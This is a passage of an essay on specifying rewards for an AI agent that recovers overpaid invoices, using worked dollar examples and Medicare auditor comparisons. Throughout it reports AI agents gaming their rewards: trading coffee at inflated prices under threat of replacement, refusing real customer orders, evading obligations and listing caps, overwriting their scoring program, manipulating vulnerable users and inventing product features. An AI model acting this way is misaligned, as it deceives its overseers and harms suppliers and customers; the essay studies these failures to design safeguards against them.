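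CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, McAleese and colleagues gave the answer and the critique to another reviewer, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated such answers similarly low only 6% of the time. The critic found real mistakes that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports didn't reveal a serious one. The 24% figure may also be too high, since the reviewers had read the critic's argument before judging the answers.

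Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, described at the start, comes closer to isolating the effect of penalizing false alarms. Models that called a program buggy gave up the reward for the verdict "correct", and this loss acted as a penalty for false reports. When the reward for a proven bug was about three times as large as the reward for "correct", a report was worth filing if it had more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding, and two models filed a great many false ones. When it was twice as large, the break-even chance rose to one in two and the excess false reports disappeared. When the penalty was too high, the models passed buggy programs, which is equivalent to abstaining too much.

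### From test questions to recovery claims

None of these experiments trained an agent to recover money. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment with bug reports is the closest match. Wei and colleagues' question-answering tests show more fully how errors and abstentions change together, but they differ from recovery work in ways that affect the result.

The most important difference is that Wei and colleagues graded every answer during training. Suppose the grader had caught only half of the wrong answers and marked the rest correct. A model certain to be wrong would then gain a point half the time and lose one half the time, averaging zero, the same as for abstaining. With any chance of being right, it would do better to answer, so the ternary reward would give it no reason to abstain. Restoring the 50% threshold would require a deduction of 3 points instead of 1.

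A developer who trained a recovery agent on appeal outcomes could easily be in this position. Hospitals leave many collections unappealed, and a reward based on appeals would count even the mistaken ones as successes.

The questions in these tests were also all worth the same, while recovery claims vary greatly in size. Suppose an agent's reward is the dollars it recovers, minus $1,000 for each wrong claim, and every wrong claim is caught. A $500 claim is then worth filing only if it has more than a 67% chance of being right, but a $10,000 claim is worth filing at anything above 9%. The agent would be much less careful with large claims than with small ones, and this can't be seen in tests where every question has the same stakes.

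Unlike a model answering trivia questions, whose answers don't change the correct answer to the next question, a recovery agent may be able to affect how many errors there are to find. The bicycle and vase experiments cover this possibility, but their agents had no information from outside their small worlds. A language model starts with far more information, which may include good reasons to report a billing fault promptly and a better estimate of how much it could earn by waiting.

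## How to specify the reward for an AI agent that recovers value

Suppose a company has paid 1,000 invoices of $1,000 each and trains an AI agent to recover the payments it should not have made. The agent can sort the invoices into three groups.

| Invoices | Number | Chance that a claim is right | Average net value of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90% | $750 |
| Doubtful | 200 | 50% | −$250 |
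| Weak | 700 | 5% | −$1,375 |

A right claim is worth $1,000. A wrong claim does $1,500 of harm on average, most of it to the supplier, and suppliers get 30% of wrong claims reversed. Claiming on only the strong invoices produces a net value of $75,000, and adding the doubtful ones cuts that to $25,000.

Now suppose the agent's reward is the money it recovers, and the company removes the reward for any claim that a supplier gets reversed. Even a weak claim then earns $715 on average, so the agent makes claims on all 1,000 invoices, only 225 of which are correct. Its reward is $767,500, while the net value is −$937,500.

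A designer can repair this reward in several ways. A sensible first step is to correct what the reward measures, because penalties and reviews won't help much if the agent is working toward the wrong total.

### Count net value against a baseline

Sanborn earned a commission on taxes the Treasury was already collecting. To avoid rewarding an AI agent for similar recoveries, training would use a reward equal to the value of its correct claims, minus the harm from wrong ones, minus a baseline of what would have been recovered anyway. If the company's ordinary checks would have caught 40 of the 90 overpayments among the strong invoices, claiming that group adds $35,000 to the reward instead of $75,000.

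The company could estimate the baseline by keeping the agent away from a random tenth of its invoices and measuring how much it recovers from them without the agent. It would recover some money from those invoices later, or lose it. CMS uses a cruder rule that permanently bars recovery auditors from any bill another contractor has already reviewed.

Baselines are easier to establish in simulations. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), AI agents ran a simulated online clothes shop. Most of the score depended on how much the shop's net assets grew compared with their growth under a policy that never acted. This part of the score could not fall below zero. When a small model was trained on it, the model lost money in nearly every attempt, so its attempts all scored about the same and it had nothing to learn from. Raghuvanshi and colleagues then let the training score go negative.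 In later tests, the share of attempts that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%.

Agents can also inflate a net measure. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) told AI agents running two rival coffee roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached a revenue target. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at about 60 times the market price, so each booked $30,000 in revenue. When the target was changed to net income, each sold a kilogram to the other for $12,000, booked the profit, and listed the kilogram it had bought as an asset worth $12,000.

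Such trades became rare once the simulation revalued stock at market prices at the end of the run. The two agents then turned to the market price itself, selling each other specialty coffee at the highest price the revaluation allowed. A recovery agent could similarly overstate claims it has filed but not yet collected. It could also lower the baseline, for example by interfering with the company's ordinary checks, so whoever estimates the baseline should rely on records the agent cannot change.

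### Charge for wrong claims

Medicare's fee refund did not stop auditors from challenging disputable hospital stays, which suggests that taking back the reward is not enough. If the company could identify every wrong claim, it could deduct $1,500 for each one. The agent would gain from making a claim only if its chance of being right was above 60%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains language models with the same kind of penalty, which developers can set higher where mistakes do more harm.

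The company hears about only 30% of its wrong claims, though, so it needs to charge the agent about $7,333 for each reversal. Of that, $5,000 covers the harm ($1,500/0.3). The other $2,333 cancels what the agent earns from wrong claims that stand, which is $1,000 on 70% of them, or an average of $700 per wrong claim ($700/0.3). If the penalty were only $5,000, the agent would claim anything with more than a 44% chance of being right. It would go after the doubtful invoices too, and the net value would be $25,000 instead of $75,000.

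In simulated markets run by AI agents, making sellers pay for dishonesty seems to work. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares markets that rely on sellers' reputations with markets that also have enforceable warrants, a form of guarantee. With the warrants, the share of sellers' profit from dishonest sales fell from 22.6% to 5.1%, and both total profit and buyers' benefit rose.

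A heavy penalty may lead the agent to stop making claims. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes how this can happen in training. Once an agent declines everything, all its attempts score zero, and the training algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a study of models that learn to decline questions, penalizing the model for declining answerable questions restored many of the lost answers. A designer should use such a penalty sparingly here. Deducting $500 for each missed overpayment would lower the break-even chance from 60% to 50%, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the doubtful invoices.

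A fixed penalty also produces only one level of caution, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. If harm varies between suppliers, the penalty has to vary too. The agent is penalized only when a claim is reversed, so it can avoid the penalty by pursuing suppliers who rarely appeal.

### Wait for disputes to settle

CMS doesn't pay a recovery auditor until the second level of appeal is over, and it recalculates the fee if it later settles the dispute for part of the money. A developer can similarly store an agent's work during training and assign the reward later. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that forecast real events. Each evening, the system saved the agents' searches and predictions. A day later, it looked up what had happened, calculated the rewards and updated the models. The models' forecasts improved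 over successive rounds.

Appeals take months or years instead of a day. By the time a supplier wins, the company may have replaced the agent that made the claim. But if the company trains the agent before the appeals are finished, it will understate the expected penalty for wrong claims. Suppose it uses the $7,333 penalty and trains the agent when only half of the eventual reversals have arrived. A wrong claim then seems to cost the agent $250 on average instead of $1,500, and a doubtful invoice seems to earn it $375.

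Han and colleagues left out predictions whose outcomes their system could not find. Leaving out unresolved claims would be risky in recovery work, because wrong claims may stay in dispute longest. The company could instead give each open claim a provisional reward equal to what similar claims have turned out to be worth, such as −$250 for a doubtful invoice, and correct it when the dispute ends. Raghuvanshi and colleagues similarly valued each piece of clothing at its salvage price until it sold.

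Any cutoff date gives an agent an opportunity to game its reward. In early versions of *StoreBench*, ending the simulation canceled all open orders without a fine, and in 478 trials agents avoided at least five obligations this way. Raghuvanshi and colleagues fixed this by first enforcing every obligation that had come due and then calculating the score. A recovery agent might likewise file its worst claims just before the company closes its books.

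### Check a random sample

Medicare's reversal rates depended heavily on who chose to appeal, so the company should estimate the agent's error rate from a random sample of claims. It can also use the sample to set the training reward. Suppose reviewers check 100 of the agent's 1,000 claims, and the agent learns only from those, gaining $1,000 for each correct claim and losing $1,500 for each wrong one. The company then doesn't have to estimate the chance of an appeal or set a $7,333 penalty. At $40 a review, the sample costs $4,000, and the estimated error rate would normally be within about eight percentage points of the true rate.

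Complaints are a poor substitute for knowing whether a seller lied. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI merchants that invent product features in a simulated market where the operator sees only complaints. Penalizing every complaint hurt honest sellers, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The paper's solution ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5% and penalizes any excess more heavily for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinize them less.

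To set that extra severity, Yang and colleagues had to assume how quickly complaints fall as trust grows. In their simulation, misled buyers were about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about one with the highest. A real operator could not learn that figure from complaints alone, because it would not know which buyers had been misled, but it could get the figure from an audit sample.

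Random checks have limits as well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models, and finds that the errors a model can learn to trigger matter more than the overall error rate. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still solved 72% of math problems, compared with about 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

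Checking a small sample may not stop an agent that has found such a weakness. In the study with the "python" trigger, using a fully reliable checker on one training step in ten helped models that had stopped improving but not collapsed, which then learned slowly. Preventing a collapse required a reliable check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. In another study, where models graded themselves, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems but not when they picked them at random. The company should keep a random sample to measure accuracy and use additional reviews to investigate suspicious claims.

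### Reward corrections in both directions

Medicare's auditors collect far more in overpayments than they restore in underpayments. Suppose the company in the example has also underpaid 50 other invoices by $200 each. An agent rewarded for recoveries gets nothing for finding these underpayments, and an agent rewarded for the company's cash balance would lose $10,000 by reporting them.

A better measure is how much a correction reduces the error in what the supplier received, regardless of who gains. Recovering a $1,000 overpayment reduces the error from $1,000 to zero, so the agent earns $1,000. Taking back $1,000 that the supplier was owed raises the error from zero to $1,000, so the agent loses $1,000. If the rest of the $1,500 harm is the supplier's time and trouble, the agent loses another $500. If it later finds and repairs its own mistake, it gets back the $1,000 but not the $500, so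 it cannot profit by creating errors and fixing them.

The company then has to reward findings that cost it money, which its managers may resist. Suppliers also have no reason to appeal when the agent wrongly decides that the company owes them something. An agent that gets credit for finding underpayments could invent them without drawing complaints, so the random reviews must cover underpayment findings as well.

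### Limit what the agent can claim

CMS must approve each topic before Medicare's auditors can review it, and it caps their requests for records. Software can decide a coverage or coding question without a person only if the error is certain and a written rule covers it, or in rare cases that CMS approves separately. The company could apply similar limits when it deploys the agent, without retraining it.

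A cap on the number of claims can work well even with a bad reward. If the agent is rewarded for recoveries minus reversals, a strong claim earns it $970 on average, a doubtful one $850 and a weak one $715. If the company allows only 100 claims, the agent picks the strong ones and the net value is $75,000. With a cap of 300, it adds the doubtful ones and the net value falls to $25,000.

The cap works only if the best claims for the agent are also the best for everyone else. Suppose 70 of the weak invoices come from suppliers that never appeal. The agent earns the full $1,000 on each, more than it earns on a strong claim, so it ranks them first. Its 100 claims then produce a net loss of $73,750.

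Agents can also get around a cap, for instance by combining several demands in one claim. The clothes shop in *StoreBench* had a limit on product listings, but agents could get past it by republishing products they had withdrawn. Raghuvanshi and colleagues counted 201 such listings across 38 trials.

### Let somebody else decide

Under WISeR, the company that profits from refusing a treatment also decides whether to refuse it. Medicare's recovery auditors have less power because a different company processes the bills, calculates the overpayment and sends the demand. An AI recovery agent could similarly propose claims and leave the decision to a person or another model that is not rewarded for recoveries.

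Suppose the agent proposes all 1,000 claims and the judge approves every right one. If the judge rejects 60% of the wrong claims, the net value is still −$240,000. It breaks even at about 81% and reaches $108,750 at 90%. That is more than the agent would bring in by claiming only the strong invoices, because the judge also picks out the right claims among the doubtful and weak ones.

The designer has to measure an AI judge's accuracy while the agent is learning, as well as beforehand. Gupta and Joshi report that some AI judges approved a response consisting only of a colon. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Adding more judges helps less than it seems, because their mistakes overlap. In one study, nine leading models provided about as much independent judgment as two.

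The agent must also be unable to alter the judge or its records. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model could overwrite the program that scored it, and by the end it did so in 99.9% of its attempts.

### Stop rewarding recoveries

If these repairs cost too much, the company can stop rewarding recoveries. New Mexico took forfeiture money away from its police without a measurable rise in crime. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports and moved the reports to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

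The company could instead reward the agent for accurate estimates. The agent would look at all 1,000 invoices and state the chance that each is an overpayment. Its score for an invoice would be 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for an overpayment and 0 otherwise. If the agent believes a doubtful invoice has a 50% chance of being an overpayment, it can expect to score 0.75 by stating 50% and 0.71 by stating 70%, so it does best by reporting what it believes. A separate rule would then file every claim rated above 60%. If the estimates are right, this gives the same $75,000 as a perfectly set penalty.

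People recover less when they aren't paid a commission. Tax collectors in Punjab, for example, raised more revenue when their pay depended on it. An AI agent doesn't need a commission to keep working, so the company may lose less by dropping it. But an agent rewarded only for judging the invoices it is given has no reason to look for new kinds of error, and it may search a difficult file less thoroughly.

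The scheme also depends on knowing which invoices were actually overpaid. If the company counts every uncontested claim as an overpayment, the agent will learn to give high ratings to invoices from suppliers that don't appeal.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The $7,333 penalty depends on estimates of the harm, the chance of reversal and the strength of each claim. The table shows what happens when one of these estimates is wrong, with the true harm held at $1,500.

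| What goes wrong | What the agent claims | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strong invoices | $75,000 |
| The designer puts the harm at $800 and sets a $5,000 penalty | Strong and doubtful | $25,000 |
| The reversal rate for wrong claims falls to 20% | Strong and doubtful | $25,000 |
| The reversal rate falls to 10% | Everything | −$937,500 |
| 70 weak invoices come from suppliers that never appeal | Strong, plus those 70 | −$21,250 |
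| The agent thinks doubtful claims are 70% likely to be right | Strong and doubtful | $25,000 |

A rough estimate of harm is often good enough. Any estimate between $1,000 and $9,000 leads the agent to claim only the strong invoices, so a cautious designer could aim well above $1,500. The estimate has more room to be too high than too low, but that room shrinks if appeals sometimes overturn right claims. An estimate of $9,000 would set the penalty at about $32,300, but if appeals overturned just 2% of right claims, the agent would abandon the strong invoices at any penalty above about $19,800.

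A falling reversal rate is more dangerous. Suppliers may stop disputing claims after several exhausting disputes, even though the claims are no better than before. If the rate falls below 24%, the agent starts claiming the doubtful invoices, and below about 12.6% it claims the weak ones as well. The company might conclude from the falling rate that the agent had become more accurate. To restore the original incentive at a 10% reversal rate, the company would have to raise the penalty to $24,000.

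An agent that can influence who appeals is harder to correct, because a penalty for reversed claims does not deter claims that will never be reversed. The agent might write demands that discourage a reply, or pick suppliers with no legal staff. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings could learn to manipulate only the users whose ratings were easy to game, even when those users were a very small fraction of all users. In the invoice example, 70 defenseless suppliers are enough to turn a gain into a loss.

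Even a perfectly designed reward can fail if the agent's estimates are badly calibrated. A scoring rule of this kind "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success," according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that language models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for being right. The company can use its random reviews to correct the estimates. If half of the claims that the agent rates at 70% prove right, the filing rule should treat that rating as 50%.

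### Warning signs

Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the training reward. For a recovery agent, that means comparing recoveries with the results of random reviews and looking at which suppliers and errors the claims involve.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Recoveries rise while accuracy in random reviews falls | The agent has found wrong claims that pay |
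| Reversals fall as claims shift toward small suppliers | The agent picks suppliers that won't appeal |
| Errors are older by the time the agent reports them | It is letting losses grow |
| One billing fault keeps producing new claims | Nobody is fixing the cause |
| The company's ordinary checks catch less than before | The agent is claiming first, or interfering |
| Claims cluster just before a deadline or under a size limit | It is exploiting the cutoff |
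| Underpayment findings surge without complaints | It is inventing them |
| Claims nearly stop | The penalty is too heavy, or training has collapsed |

Each of these also has innocent explanations. Reversals might fall because the agent has improved, and an old error might have been hard to find. Reviewers can use the table to decide where to look, but they still have to read the files.

An agent that neglects ordinary work for no clear reason is also worth investigating. In *CoffeeBench*, one of the agents that had paid $12,000 for a kilogram of coffee refused orders from real customers, because roasting would have used the overpriced beans first and recorded their cost. A period of honest work does not prove that a problem has gone away. Gupta and Joshi describe models that tried to tamper with their scoring program, failed, went back to honest work for a while, and later succeeded in tampering.

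### Where lessons from contractors do not transfer

Much of the human evidence comes from collectors who had to do real work for each claim. A Medicare auditor has to pay a nurse to read a record, so it drops files that look unprofitable. An AI agent may be able to write a thousand claims for a few dollars. A rule that kept a human firm's weak claims to a tolerable number may therefore fail completely with an agent. Similarly, curl's bug bounty worked for years, until reports took almost no effort to write.

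People also respond to a penalty as soon as they read about it, and a rare but very large one in a contract can be enough to get a firm's lawyers involved. Training changes an agent only through the attempts it makes, so a $24,000 penalty that applies once in several hundred claims may hardly appear in a short training run. When it does appear, it can push the agent sharply toward making no claims. Frequent small penalties based on random reviews should train the agent more steadily.

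Language models follow instructions inconsistently. In *CoffeeBench*, adding to the prompt one sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices. But Yang and colleagues' merchants invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite an instruction to be honest. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when its instructions set the confidence threshold at only 10%. A stated rule is worth including because it is easy to add, but the company should not rely on it.

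A sentence in a prompt can also create a one-sided incentive, even if training did not. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose private instructions say that any cash refund will count against their record. A company may buy a well-trained agent from a careful developer and then give it a recovery target, so buyers need to follow the same rules as developers.

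Copies of one AI agent are likely to make the same mistake on every invoice that contains the same clause, whereas human auditors who misread a contract will often misread it in different ways. The agents' shared mistake is easier to find in a random sample, but far more damaging if nobody checks.

In other respects, agents are easier to manage. The company doesn't have to attract bidders or worry that a penalty will bankrupt them. It can also run the same situation repeatedly, which is impossible with people. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes restoring a simulated business to a chosen morning and letting an agent continue four times, with the same history and random events each time, so that differences in the results come from what the agent did. A company could do something similar with old invoices whose correct amounts it knows,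 though it could not replay how suppliers would have reacted.

### When a one-sided reward is good enough

All these safeguards cost money, and some companies don't need them. If an agent looks for duplicate invoices, a clerk can confirm each one in seconds by comparing the two. Suppose each check costs $20, catches every wrong claim, and happens before the company contacts the supplier. An agent rewarded only for confirmed recoveries would propose all 1,000 invoices. The company would recover $225,000, spend $20,000 on checks and keep $205,000. The strong invoices alone would bring in $75,000, so a penalty that deterred the agent from proposing the others would lose the company money.

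The case weakens as checks become more expensive. The 700 weak invoices contain 35 overpayments, an average of $50 per invoice. If a check costs $100, reviewing every invoice nets $125,000, while reviewing only the strong and doubtful ones nets $160,000. An agent that loses no reward for a failed proposal will still submit the weak invoices. The simplest remedy is to deduct the cost of each check from the agent's reward, which still requires no estimate of harm to suppliers.

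A capable opponent can do the clerk's job, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model of opposed advocates suggests. Suppose every supplier has an AI agent that contests each claim for $20 and defeats 95% of the wrong ones. The average harm from a wrong claim then falls from $1,500 to $70. Even if the recovery agent claims everything, the net value is about $166,000 after subtracting what suppliers spend contesting correct claims.

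This works only if the opposing agent loses something when a wrong claim stands. In *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every inflated trade that GPT-6 Astra proposed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs under the revenue target because the trade helped them too. Every supplier also needs an opposing agent, because the recovery agent has an incentive to seek out suppliers that lack one. The company could provide these agents, reward them for the wrong claims they defeat, and have a person or model with no stake in either side decide the disputes.
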